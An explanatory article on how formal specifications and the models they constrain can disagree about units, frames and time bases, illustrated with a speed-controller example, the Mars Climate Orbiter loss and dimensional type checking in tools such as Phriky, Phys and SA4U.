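# Units, types and interpretation mismatches between a specification and the model it constrains

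## What does it mean for a specification and a model to disagree about a variable?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as it should. Engineers apply it to aircraft controllers, computer chips and medical devices, and increasingly to systems that contain AI. It needs a specification, a world model and a verifier. The specification is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do, written over named variables, such as "the speed v never exceeds 30". The world model, or simply the model, is a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings behave. The verifier is a procedure, usually a computer program, that proves, refutes or bounds the claim that the model satisfies the specification.

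A successful proof establishes that every behaviour the model allows meets the specification. This is stronger than testing, which samples only some behaviours, but it is still a mathematical result, and whether it carries over to a real car depends on matters outside the proof. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) includes among these the assumptions, the abstractions and the correspondence between the formal artifact and the deployed system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise treats the match between the verified model and the implemented system as one test of the quality of formal evidence. The link between the specification and the model is easy to overlook. Both contain a variable called v, but the proof does not guarantee that the people who wrote them meant the same thing by it.

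### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one equipped with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification has to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk. The verifier has to supply a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof certificate or a bound on a probability, that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. The world model has to cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification.

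Their formal version starts from a set S of world states, a set A of actions and a set O of observations. A policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing actions, given what it has observed and done so far. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. It returns a set because the modellers may not know which distribution is right. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a value between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

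The definition doesn't specify what the elements of S are. They could be lists of numbers, but the definition has no place to record that the fourth number is a speed in metres per second. Dalrymple and colleagues have the specification use the world model's own terms, so it can't refer to a variable the model lacks, but its author can still interpret a variable differently from the modeller. There will often be several authors. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of an autonomous vehicle, domain experts write some components of the world model, other components come from data, and the specification is a "rulebook" whose rules may each use a different formalism.

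Disagreements between a specification and its model matter more as proofs become easier to produce. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and surrounding assumptions as AI scales up proof search. People will still have to understand and audit these carefully.

### Interpretation, and a valid proof of the wrong speed limit

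An interpretation links each formal variable to a real quantity in a particular unit, reference frame and time base. The software engineer Michael Jackson developed the idea for software requirements. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) concluded that a description without its interpretation is "literally meaningless". He called a single entry in an interpretation a designation, which pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising what the term stands for. The rule has to be informal because the world it describes is informal. For the term Mother(x, y), the rule "x is the genetic mother of y" is clear enough for most purposes, while "x is the mother of y" doesn't settle whether stepmothers and adoptive mothers count.

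Two artifacts have an interpretation mismatch when each is consistent on its own but the same variable has a different interpretation in each. A proof can remain valid despite such a mismatch, as a small example shows.

Take a car with a speed controller. The model has one variable, v, the speed in metres per second, and advances in steps of one second. At each step the controller adds a tenth of the difference between 30 and the current speed:

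v_next = v + 0.1 × (30 − v) = 0.9v + 3

The car may start at any speed from 0 to 30, and the specification requires v ≤ 30 at every step. This holds at the start by assumption. If it holds at one step, then v_next is at most 0.9 × 30 + 3 = 30, so it also holds at the next step. By induction, it holds at every step.

The 30 in the specification, however, was meant as the speed limit on a residential street, in kilometres per hour. The proof is correct, but the limit it establishes is 30 metres per second, which is 30 × 3.6 = 108 km/h. From a standing start, the car in the model passes 30 km/h during the fourth second and reaches about 95 km/h after twenty seconds. If it starts at 108 km/h, it stays at that speed.

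A better verifier would not have caught the mismatch. The verifier in effect checks that, for every number x, if x ≤ 30 then 0.9x + 3 ≤ 30, which is true even if x is a temperature or a bank balance. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees and place at the top one whose proof is concise enough for people to read and check. But a reader could check every line of this proof without seeing a unit. If the formula had expressed the specification author's intention, 3.6v ≤ 30, the same verifier would have refuted the claim.

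If the model holds speed in kilometres per hour but the author was thinking in metres per second, the formal speed limit is stricter than the intended one. The proof may fail for an acceptable controller, or the car may be oddly slow, and somebody then has a reason to investigate. A mismatch that loosens the specification gives nobody that reason, so the mismatches that reach deployment are probably the more dangerous ones.

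Human review is a weaker safeguard than one might hope because, as Jackson explains, readers who have no explicit designations infer a term's meaning from the statements that contain it. When a statement looks false, they reinterpret the term so that the statement looks true. A reviewer who knows that the model uses metres per second may well read v ≤ 30 as a motorway speed limit and accept it.

### Quantities, units, dimensions, kinds and types

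The trouble with v ≤ 30 is that it compares bare numbers, and metrology, the science of measurement, has a precise vocabulary for what is missing. ISO's *Quantities and units*, part of the international vocabulary of the field, defines a quantity as a property whose magnitude one can express as a number together with a reference. The reference is usually a unit: an agreed amount, such as the metre, with which to compare other quantities of the same kind. The number alone is the numerical value. In symbols, the numerical value of a quantity Q is

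{Q} = Q / [Q]

where [Q] is the unit. A mass of 5.7 kg has the numerical value 5.7 in kilograms and 5,700 in grams, and it is the same mass. A relation between quantities, such as "the speed is at most 30 km/h", holds or fails whatever unit anyone uses. A relation between numerical values depends on the unit. The specification in the example is a relation between numerical values that its author took for a relation between quantities.

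The dimension of a quantity is how it is built from base quantities such as length (L), mass (M) and time (T), ignoring numerical factors. Speed has dimension LT⁻¹ and force has LMT⁻². Quantities can be added only if they have the same dimension. In an example from NIST, the US standards institute, a property line moves by 3 m, and the 3 m can be added to the width of the lot but not to its area. Metres per second and kilometres per hour have the same dimension, so a quantity's dimension does not show which of the two units it is in.

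A quantity kind is narrower than a dimension and groups quantities that people regard as comparable. Torque and energy have the same dimension, but by convention they are different kinds. ISO calls the division into kinds "to some extent arbitrary".

A type is a label that a programming or specification language attaches to a value. The type determines which operations the language permits on that value. Most types, such as integer, real number and string, describe how a value is stored. A semantic type also records what the value means. In *Physical-type correctness in scientific Python*, Foster and Tregeagle (2018) point out that Fortran, C and Python, the major languages of scientific computing, have no type for dimension or unit, so programs represent physical quantities as variables of type real. *Domain Analysis & Description* (2018) similarly observes that most attributes of real things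 end up as numbers in software, and that type checking in most software concerns those numbers.

In practice, the interpretation is kept in variable names, comments and people's memories. *Interpreted Formalisms for Configurations* (Tang, Sullivan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an altitude in metres above the ground that a program stores as an integer, perhaps named "alt" and explained in a comment. The integer type permits −1, which is meaningless for this altitude, and usually nothing prevents the program from adding the altitude to a number of feet. Sullivan and two other researchers had earlier proposed pairing code with an explicit, checkable interpretation, and called the pair an interpreted formalism. The altitude would then be described as a non-negative integer in metres above ground level, and software could check the code against that description. The 2017 paper extends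 this approach from code to configuration settings. An interface contract serves a related purpose at the boundary between components. It specifies what a component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, which may include units, frames and timing.

### The ways to disagree

Units are the best-known of several sources of mismatch, largely because a unit mismatch led to the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. The examples below again concern a car.

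| What differs | The specification's author means | The model holds |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Speed in kilometres per hour | Speed in metres per second |
| Quantity kind | Torque on an axle, in newton metres | Energy delivered to the axle, which has the same dimension |
| Reference frame or sign | Distance to an obstacle from the front bumper, positive ahead | Distance from the centre of the car, or positive behind |
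| Time base | "Within 3" as three seconds | Three steps of a tenth of a second each |
| Scaling | A gap in metres, from 0 to 200 | The same gap squeezed into the range 0 to 1 for a neural network |
| Wiring | The speed at which the car is moving | The speed that the controller requested |

Several of these mismatches can affect one variable at once, and tools have begun to account for that. *SA4U* (2022) presents a checker for drone software that treats metres and centimetres as different types and records a reference frame along with the unit. Tang and colleagues add stale sensor readings as a hazard. For example, a speed reading from two seconds ago has the right unit and frame but is out of date.

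In a wiring error, the variable is connected to the wrong quantity, so no conversion factor or change of axes can repair it. Jackson's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where a control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The requirement was that the indicator show "shut" if and only if the valve was shut, but it showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that actuated the valve. Jackson counts this among the contributory causes of the accident, and argues that the lack of a clear designation for "the valve is shut" made the mistake easy to make.

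### Two neighbouring problems

An interpretation mismatch differs from both an inaccurate model and a specification that captures the wrong goal. Jackson's lift example helps to separate the three. He writes the general argument as E, S ⊢ R, meaning that one can deduce the requirement R from assertions E about the environment and a specification S of the machine. (His S covers only the machine's behaviour at its interface, so R is closer to what "specification" means elsewhere in AI safety, and E is closer to the world model.) E includes the assertions that a sensor switches on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and that the car rises another 8 inches once the motor is off. If the machine cuts the motor when the sensor switches on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor.

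If the brakes wear and the car coasts for 10 inches, the model is inaccurate. If a wheelchair user needs a smaller step than R allows, the requirement is wrong, even if the lift meets it. Now suppose the engineer who measured the coasting distance wrote down 8 and meant centimetres. Both assertions are true as their authors understood them. The deduction proceeds as before, but the car stops about five inches below the floor. Here the mismatch is between two statements inside the model, which can happen whenever a model has more than one source.

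The repairs differ too. An inaccurate model needs new equations or measurements, and a wrong requirement needs a new decision about what people want. A unit mismatch needs only a conversion, which doesn't change what anyone believes or wants.

The boundary between a mismatch and an error in the specification or the model is not firm. If v is read in metres per second, v ≤ 30 can be called a wrong specification, since it permits 108 km/h on a residential street. The model can equally be called inaccurate if v is read in kilometres per hour, since every speed is then wrong by a factor of 3.6. Both descriptions are fair, but they omit that each artifact was correct under its author's reading of v, so checking either one with its own author would reveal no error.

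The usual allowances for model error do not cover this kind of mismatch. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple one. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy proved to satisfy the specification over those steps should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, that is about 90 per cent. But the car model in the example could be perfect, with ε = 0, and the car would still break the intended limit. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is inaccurate. A monitor comparing predicted and measured speed, both in metres per second, would detect no discrepancy while the car travelled at 108 km/h.

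## How was Mars Climate Orbiter lost to a wrong unit?

Mars Climate Orbiter was a NASA spacecraft meant to study Martian weather from orbit and relay signals from Mars Polar Lander, which was following it. It launched on 11 December 1998. On 23 September 1999 it fired its main engine to enter orbit, passed behind the planet four minutes later and never made contact again. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built and operated the spacecraft, while a team at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it.

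Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because engineers failed to convert English units to metric ones when they exchanged data. Most people remember this explanation, which the Los Angeles Times gave in *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) adds that a written specification had already set the unit, and that the navigators saw signs of the error five months before arrival.

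### From thruster to trajectory

The spacecraft controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, flywheels that turn the craft when they change speed. Sunlight pressing on its asymmetrical solar array made the wheels build up momentum. To keep them within their working range, the craft periodically slowed them and fired small thrusters to balance the change. NASA calls this an angular momentum desaturation, or AMD. Each firing also pushed the craft slightly off its path, so the navigators had to include the pushes in their trajectory model.

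After a thruster firing, the spacecraft sent data about it to Earth. A ground program called SM_FORCES ("small forces") processed the data and wrote the results to the AMD file, which JPL's navigation software used to work out how the firing had changed the trajectory. One value in the file was the impulse bit, the impulse (force multiplied by time) that a thruster delivers in one pulse.

The project's Software Interface Specification covered this file and required the impulse bit in newton-seconds. SM_FORCES used thruster data in English units and wrote the values in pound-seconds instead. The navigation software treated them as newton-seconds, in line with the specification.

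A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so for any impulse J

{J} in newton-seconds = 4.45 × {J} in pound-seconds

The number in the file was therefore too small, and the navigation software underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. In other words, it left out about 78 per cent of each push. (NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for safety training, has this backwards and describes the ground software as increasing the figures.)

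The individual errors were tiny. *Angular Momentum Desaturation File* (Ekelund, 1996) gives some idea of their scale. It specifies the interface for the same kind of file on an earlier orbiter, Mars Global Surveyor, though Climate Orbiter's thrusters and file layout may have differed. In one sample event, a thruster fires 31 pulses of 0.44 newton-seconds each, or 13.64 newton-seconds in all. That would change the speed of a 629 kg spacecraft, Climate Orbiter's mass at launch, by 2.2 centimetres per second. With the wrong unit, the navigation software would have counted only 0.5. Over 100 days, the missing 1.7 centimetres per second adds up to about 145 km, if one ignores gravity and assumes that nobody corrects the course.

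Desaturations were also 10 to 14 times more frequent than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the craft 180 degrees every day so that the effects of sunlight on the lopsided array would cancel out. They later dropped the flip as unnecessary, but the navigators did not hear of the decision or its effect on the trajectory.

### Five months of warnings

For the first four months of the flight, the navigators could not use the AMD files because they had format errors and incorrect data on the craft's orientation. Lockheed emailed the navigators when a desaturation was occurring, and they tried to model its effect from the timing alone. They began using corrected files in April 1999, and within about a week they could see that the files understated the effect of the firings.

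The navigators could not tell by how much, because they relied on the Doppler shift, a change in the frequency of the craft's radio signal that shows how fast it is moving towards or away from Earth. For a velocity change Δv at an angle θ to the line of sight, the Doppler shift measures only Δv × cos θ, which is 17 per cent of the change at 80 degrees and zero at 90. Most of the thrust in a desaturation was perpendicular to the line of sight. It was also mostly perpendicular to the flight path, and the resulting error put the craft closer to Mars than the navigators estimated.

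Other signs appeared as the spacecraft approached Mars. The navigators computed its path from Doppler data, from range data (its distance from Earth) and from both together. The Doppler-only solutions consistently put the path closer to Mars than the others did, and nobody resolved the disagreement. The navigators discussed the discrepancies by email instead of using JPL's formal procedure for reporting anomalies.

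On 15 September the craft made its last planned course correction, which should have brought it to 226 km above Mars at its first periapse, the lowest point of the orbit. Over the next week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km. About an hour before the engine burn, when Mars's gravity was strongly affecting the tracking data, the estimate fell to as low as 110 km. NASA considered 80 km the minimum survivable altitude. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre but had not prepared one, and the sequence already running on the spacecraft left no time to upload and check it.

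The radio signal disappeared 49 seconds earlier than predicted. On 27 September the navigators asked the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies in the velocity changes, and the factor of 4.45 was discovered two days later. A reconstruction with corrected values put the first periapse at 57 km. The craft had either broken up in the atmosphere or passed through it and gone into orbit around the Sun.

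### Which checks would have caught it?

Unit types inside SM_FORCES might not have caught the error. They can stop a program from adding newton-seconds to pound-seconds, but a program that uses pound-seconds throughout never does this. Checking only dimensions would have been even weaker, because both units measure impulse. Unit types would have helped if a programmer had declared the output to be in newton-seconds, but that required attention to the interface specification, which NASA's Board found the developers had not used properly.

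Even perfect unit types in both programs would not have been enough, because types do not survive the trip through a plain file. While a program is being compiled or run, the compiler or the program itself keeps track of each value's type. When the program writes the value out as text, only the characters of the number go into the file, unless a programmer has arranged for more. A line in Ekelund's sample file ends with

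`IMPULSE BIT= 0.44000`

The words "Newton seconds" appear in the specification but not in the file. A program that reads this line converts the characters back into a number and gives it the type its programmer declared. JPL's programmers would have declared newton-seconds, as the specification required. The trajectory would have been wrong even though both programs would have passed their type checks.

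A unit tag in the file, such as "lbf-s" after the number, could have closed this gap if the navigation software had read the tag and either converted the value or rejected the file. The tag would have been correct if SM_FORCES had generated it from the unit actually used in the calculation. But if a programmer had typed "N-s" into the output template because the specification called for newton-seconds, the label would have been false, which is arguably worse than having none. The Surveyor format also had little room for a tag, since the impulse value ends in column 79 of an 80-column line. One header line was free for comments, but someone would have had to program the navigation software to look there.

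Testing SM_FORCES against the interface specification was the check most likely to catch the fault before launch. A tester would take a firing of known impulse, say 0.44 newton-seconds per pulse, run the program and find about 0.099 in the file. The expected value would have to come from a source other than the program's own thruster data, or the test would repeat the mistake. A test that checked only the layout, with the right labels in the right columns, would have missed the error. The Board found no sign that anyone had tested the software end to end, and the months of format errors suggest that even the layout had received little testing. In a second report, NASA (2000) added that the project had not identified the software as mission-critical, a designation that would have brought it closer review.

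The file format also allowed a cruder check that needed no unit tag. Each thruster line in the Surveyor sample gives the length of a pulse and its impulse. Dividing 0.44 newton-seconds by 0.1 seconds gives an average force of 4.4 newtons. If the impulse had been recorded in pound-seconds, the result would have been 0.99, and anyone who knew the thruster's rated force in newtons could have seen that this was far too low. The specification lists "None" under "failure protection, detection, recovery features".

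Comparison with tracking data showed that something was wrong, but the geometry hid the size of the error. The spacecraft's own software did the thruster calculation correctly, in metric units, and the spacecraft routinely sent the resulting velocity changes to Earth. The navigators did not know this until long after launch. NASA's Board thought that comparing these data with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the problem. Comparing them with the ground software's figures would have been simpler still. The two sets should have differed after every firing by a factor of about 4.45, which many engineers would recognise as the number of newtons in a pound-force.

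Unlike in the speeding car example, the mismatch was inside the world model, between the thruster data and the equations of motion. It made the model's predictions wrong, so measurements could help.

### The error and the missing checks

The Board named one root cause, the failure to use metric units in SM_FORCES. NASA's procedures define a root cause as the first action or omission in the chain of events that policy, practice or individual discipline could have controlled, so a root cause is not necessarily the most important failure.

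The Board also listed eight contributing causes:

- Nobody detected that the model of the spacecraft's velocity changes was wrong.
- The navigation team was unfamiliar with the spacecraft.
- The team did not carry out the emergency course correction.
- Systems engineering did not adequately handle the transition from development to operations.
- Communication between parts of the project was poor.
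- The navigation team had too few people. The operations project was running three Mars missions at once.
- Training was inadequate, including training in the use of the interface specification.
- Verification and validation did not adequately cover the ground software.

NASA's managers blamed the missing checks more than the wrong unit. "The problem here was not the error," said Edward Weiler, NASA's head of space science, in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* (1999). He blamed NASA's systems engineering and its checks and balances for failing to detect it. Tom Gavin of JPL, quoted in NASA's 2009 case study, blamed the failure to look at the system "end-to-end" and thought it unfair to rely on any one person.

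A commentary in The Space Review goes further and blames managers for refusing to act until the navigators could "prove the probe was off course". The Board's account is less one-sided, since it found that the navigators had not communicated their concerns effectively. But in its second report, NASA faulted the project's leaders for not giving staff the authority and sense of responsibility to raise problems.

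The managers' view is persuasive. Using the wrong unit is an ordinary mistake, and either a test with one known impulse or a comparison with the spacecraft's own figures would probably have exposed it. But someone had to decide to do them. The agreement to use newton-seconds was in a document that people could overlook, and neither program checked the numbers against it.

The Board recommended auditing all data passing between Mars Polar Lander's JPL navigators and its spacecraft operators for compliance with the interface specification. The navigation team patched the software, and the lander reached Mars on the correct trajectory, but it crashed because of unrelated software problems in its descent sequence.

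## How does dimensional analysis work as a type check, and what does it catch?

Scientists and engineers have long used dimensional analysis as a quick check on equations. If one side is a length and the other a time, the equation is wrong. A type checker, the part of a compiler that examines types before a program runs, can apply the same check to every line of a program. It can also check a specification or a world model, since these too consist largely of sums, products and comparisons.

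### Dimensions as lists of exponents

With the base quantities in a fixed order, say length, mass and time, each dimension is a vector of three exponents. *A Discipline of Programming with Quantities* (2022) writes velocity, which is length × time⁻¹, as (1, 0, −1). Force is (1, 1, −2) and a plain number is (0, 0, 0). Multiplying two quantities adds their vectors, so force times velocity is (2, 1, −3), the dimension of power.

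With d(x) for the dimension of x, the typing rules are short:

- a + b and a − b require d(a) = d(b), and the result has that dimension too.
- a × b has dimension d(a) + d(b), and a ÷ b has dimension d(a) − d(b).
- a < b requires d(a) = d(b), and the result is true or false.
- Storing a value in a variable requires the two to have the same dimension.
- A numeral such as 2 or 0.1 has dimension (0, 0, 0), but zero may take any dimension.

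The rules for arithmetic and comparison follow *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* (Kennedy, 1997). Kennedy's types carry units instead of dimensions, but the algebra is the same. He makes the exception for zero because a function that sums a list of lengths has to return something when the list is empty.

These rules reject the specification v ≤ 30 from the speeding car example, since v is a speed and 30 is a plain number. The author would have to declare 30 as a speed and, if the checker tracks units, give its unit. This requirement is useful because it will probably make the author think about the unit, but an author who writes "30 m/s" out of habit will still pass the check.

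### Inferring what nobody declared

Declaring the dimension of every variable is tedious, but a checker can infer many of the dimensions. Each operation gives an equation between dimension vectors. *Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management* (2026) explains that these equations form a linear system over the integers, which has one solution, a family of solutions or none.

The car's controller can serve as an example if its formula shows the length of the time step:

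v_next = v + c × (w − v) × Δt

Here w is the target speed, Δt is the length of a step and c sets how strongly the controller reacts. (The original formula used a step of one second and a single factor of 0.1 for c × Δt.) Suppose the programmer declares only that v is a speed and Δt a time. The subtraction gives

d(w) = d(v) = (1, 0, −1)

and the addition gives

d(c) + d(v) + d(Δt) = d(v), so d(c) = −d(Δt) = (0, 0, −1)

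The checker infers that c is a rate per second. If the programmer had not declared Δt either, the equations would require only that d(c) = −d(Δt), and each choice for Δt would give a different solution. If the programmer had kept the declaration of Δt but declared c as a plain number, there would be no solution and the checker would report an error.

The exponents have to be whole numbers. If a program multiplies x by itself and stores the result as a speed, then 2 × d(x) = (1, 0, −1), which no vector of integers satisfies. A language could allow halves, but Kennedy thinks a unit such as kg^½ is a sign that someone should choose different base units.

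Ordinary type inference cannot solve these equations because it fills in unknowns until two expressions are literally identical. Kennedy (2001), in *Typing units correctly*, a post to a programming mailing list, explained why this fails for units. If the product of two unknown units, a × b, has to equal metre × second, literal matching finds a = metre and b = second. It misses other solutions, such as a = second and b = metre, or a = metre² and b = second/metre. The solver has to treat units as an Abelian group, in which the order of multiplication does not matter and every unit has an inverse.

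When the equations have a family of solutions, the code works for many units, which is often what the programmer wants. A squaring function should turn metres into square metres and seconds into square seconds. Its type is "from u to u², for every unit u". A function that estimates the slope of f from

(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h

has an equally general type. If x is in unit u₁ and f(x) in unit u₂, the slope is in u₂/u₁. A checker can infer this from the formula alone, and without such general types a programmer would need a separate squaring function for each unit.

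### What a passing check proves

Kennedy proved that a program which passes the check behaves the same under any change of units. Take any function e with the type "from u to u², for every u". Whatever its code, it must satisfy

e(k × x) = k² × e(x)

for every positive conversion factor k. To convert kilograms to pounds, k is about 2.2, so 10 kg becomes 22 lb. The squares are 100 and 484, and 484 is 2.2² × 100.

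The proof compares two runs of the same program, the second with every length multiplied by a positive number k. Lengths in the second run should be k times those in the first, areas k² times, and plain numbers the same. Addition preserves this pattern, since kx + ky = k(x + y), and so does multiplication, since kx × ky = k²xy. Comparison gives the same answer in both runs because k is positive. Kennedy shows by induction on the typing rules that every program built from these operations also preserves the pattern. The rules forbid adding a length to a plain number, which would break the pattern because kx + 1 is not k(x + 1).

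If the program returns true or false, its result cannot depend on the units. A specification that passes the check is therefore a relation between quantities. The earlier example, v ≤ 30, was not one because 30 has no unit.

The theorem covers only changes of scale. Kennedy notes that some units, such as decibels, are not linear and that others, such as degrees Celsius, do not start at zero. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so no single factor k converts one scale to the other.

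One consequence is that nobody can write a useful square root function of type "from u² to u, for every u" with basic arithmetic alone. An approximate root-finder needs a first guess, and the only value it can produce in an unknown unit is zero, which doesn't work as a first guess. If the function always started from 1, its error would depend on whether the input was in square metres or square feet. Kennedy instead has the caller supply the first guess, with its unit. The same reasoning applies to any fixed tolerance or threshold in a program that handles physical quantities, because such a number has a unit even if nobody has written it down.

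The check also rejects some programs whose behaviour is consistent, so an alarm does not always mean that the answer is wrong. The geometric mean of a list of lengths is a length, but the usual code first multiplies all the lengths together, and the unit of that product depends on how many there are. A programmer can pass the check by dividing every length by the first one and multiplying the final result by that length.

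### Wrong constants

Dimensional analysis cannot detect a wrong dimensionless constant, because a function that behaves consistently under changes of unit still does so when multiplied by seven.

A pendulum shows how far dimensions go. Suppose its period t may depend on its length l, its mass, the acceleration due to gravity g and the angle θ of its swing. As Kennedy notes, dimensions alone then force the form

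t = √(l/g) × φ(θ)

for some function φ. This is an instance of the Buckingham pi theorem, which reduces an equation between quantities to one between dimensionless combinations of them. The mass has dropped out, which is an impressive result for so little work. For small swings φ(θ) is about 2π, but dimensional analysis cannot supply that number. A program that used π instead would pass the check and give a one-metre pendulum a period of 1.0 seconds instead of 2.0.

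The controller's factor of 0.1 carries the same risk. It is a plain number, so v + 0.1 × (w − v) passes the check whatever the step length. If a programmer shortened the step from one second to a tenth of a second and kept the factor at 0.1, the controller would react about ten times as fast.

Conversion factors, such as the 3.6 between metres per second and kilometres per hour, are also dimensionless constants, so a checker that tracks only dimensions will miss a forgotten conversion just as it misses a forgotten factor of 2. *A Discipline of Programming with Quantities* points out that dimensions would be enough if everyone used a single system of units.

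### Centimetres minus metres

*SA4U* describes a bug in ArduPilot, an open-source drone autopilot, that illustrates the difference. One function predicted the drone's vertical distance from an obstacle after a given time. It took the current separation in centimetres, subtracted the closing speed in metres per second multiplied by the time, and divided the result by 100 to get metres.

Suppose the separation is 500 cm and it closes at 2 m/s for 2 seconds. The drone covers 4 of the 5 metres, which leaves 1 metre. The faulty code computed

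(500 − 2 × 2) / 100 = 4.96

and reported almost 5 metres. The closing speed had hardly any effect on the answer, so the firmware could fail to recognise that the drone would pass too close to the obstacle.

A dimension checker accepts this code because both sides of the subtraction are lengths. *SA4U* adds an entry to the dimension vector, the base-10 logarithm of the unit's size. With that entry first, a centimetre is (−2; 1, 0, 0) and a metre is (0; 1, 0, 0). The closing speed multiplied by the time has the vector of a metre, not a centimetre, so the checker reports an error. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the new entry follows the same rules as the exponents and the equations stay linear. In this notation a kilometre per hour is (−0.56; 1, 0, −1) and a metre per second is (0; 1, 0, −1), so a checker could have caught the speeding car's mismatch if both authors had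 declared their units.

Dividing a length by 100 may convert centimetres to metres, or it may give a hundredth of the length in the same unit. Both results are lengths, so the difference doesn't matter to a dimension check, but a unit check depends on which one the programmer meant. The cleanest solution is to give the constant a unit, here 100 centimetres per metre, so that the usual rule for division gives the result the correct unit. Existing code rarely does this. The title of *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (2026) suggests that how best to combine unit types with conversion is still a research topic.

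### How common are unit errors?

According to *SA4U*, unit errors account for over 10 per cent of bugs in drone firmware, and over 30 per cent of them cause crashes. The first figure comes from *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), by Taylor, Boubin and colleagues, but *SA4U* reports it differently from the original.

Taylor and colleagues started with more than 22,000 issues reported for ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source autopilot. They kept those that developers had labelled as bugs and fixed between 2016 and 2020, and removed duplicates and irrelevant cases, which left 277. Of these, 183 were "semantic" bugs, in which the code uses the computer and the sensors properly but does the wrong thing. Incorrect unit conversions contributed to over 10 per cent of the semantic bugs. About 18 of the 277 bugs (6.5 per cent) involved incorrect units or orientation conversions.

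The 6.5 per cent includes errors of reference frame as well as forgotten conversion factors, such as an altitude above sea level that the navigation code treated as an altitude above the launch point. It excludes any error that nobody noticed. Taylor and colleagues give no crash rate for unit errors. The 30 per cent may come from their underlying data, since Max Taylor and Feng Qin worked on both papers, but with about 18 bugs it would be based on five or six crashes.

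Another way to estimate frequency is to search code for errors that nobody has reported. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) does this for robots that use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of software libraries through which the parts of a robot exchange standard messages. The ROS documentation gives units for many message fields, and the team spent three to four days listing the units of 246 such fields and similar values. Their tool, Phriky, follows these values through a program and applies the typing rules wherever the units are known.

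Phriky found unit inconsistencies in 11 per cent of 213 open-source robot systems, totalling about 934,000 lines of code. One robot's distance calculation added metres to square metres, and the developers fixed it as soon as the researchers asked about it. A later run on 3,484 code repositories, with 5.9 million lines, found 357 inconsistencies in 6 per cent of them. Three quarters of these inconsistencies were variables that held values in more than one unit. Both percentages are probably too low, because Phriky can't infer a variable's units until a value from a ROS message or a familiar mathematical function reaches it.

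### Guessing units from names and test flights

A checker can apply the typing rules only if it knows the units, and most programs declare none. In *Phys* (2018), Kate, Ore and colleagues present a tool of the same name that infers units from hints in the code. For example, the variable name `linearSpeedXMps_` suggests metres per second. Phys gives such hints a weight of 0.7, because programmers often choose misleading names, and gives 0.95 to firmer evidence, such as one variable being copied to another. It then combines the hints into a probability for each possible unit. On 30 files, Phys assigned units to 783 variables, compared with 302 for Phriky.

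The extra reach exposed some subtle errors. In one robot, the code took the difference between a speed in metres per second and a wheel's rate of rotation. The wheels still turned in the right direction, but at the wrong speed, and the size of the error depended on their radius. Kate and colleagues observe that engineers in this situation often blame the motor controller and adjust its settings, which can make the robot unstable.

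Phys treats centimetres and metres as the same unit, so it would miss the ArduPilot bug. *SA4U* gets more exact units from two other sources. One is the set of definition files for MAVLink, the protocol that drones and ground stations use to exchange messages. These files give the unit of each field. Mistakes are easy to make because over 450 fields hold distances in metres and another 35 hold them in centimetres.

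The other source is a simulated flight. SA4U records the firmware's variables while a simulated drone takes off, visits eight waypoints and lands. It compares each variable with physical quantities from the simulator, whose units are known. If a variable always stays within 5 per cent of the altitude in metres, SA4U classifies it as an altitude in metres. If the drone's altitude eventually reaches whatever value a variable holds, the variable is probably a target altitude in the same unit. SA4U turns all this into equations and reports an error when a solver finds that they have no solution.

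SA4U found 14 previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, and Phys found none of them. Only two of the 14 confused units of the same dimension, such as a GPS driver that failed to convert milliseconds to microseconds. Twelve involved reference frames according to the paper's list of bugs, though its text gives the number as 13. PhysFrame, a later extension of Phys, does track frames. Telling centimetres from metres therefore accounts for few of the bugs SA4U found, at least in firmware that many people had already tested.

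Most of the 14 bugs also spanned more than one function. *SA4U*'s explanation is that programmers remember the units of the variables they are working with, and that even simple tests expose a mistake inside one function. They are more likely to misunderstand what another function expects, because nobody has documented it formally. There is a similar risk when different people write a specification and the model it constrains.

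### False alarms and deliberate mismatches

The researchers checked their tools' reports by hand.

| Tool | Code examined | Correct reports | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phriky, all units known | 213 robot systems | 40 | 6 |
| Phriky, some units unknown | The same 213 systems | 64 | 107 |
| Phys | 30 files | 54 | 2 |
| Phys | 60 files, chosen because Phys had reported errors in them | 156 | 34 |
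| SA4U | 5 files of drone firmware | 20, including duplicates | 12 |

Phriky is reliable when every unit in an expression is known. All six of its false alarms in those cases came from one piece of vector arithmetic, in which programmers deliberately store an area in a field meant for a length. When some units are unknown, most of its reports are wrong. Plain constants are a common cause, because the code does not show whether 10,000 is a pure number or has a unit.

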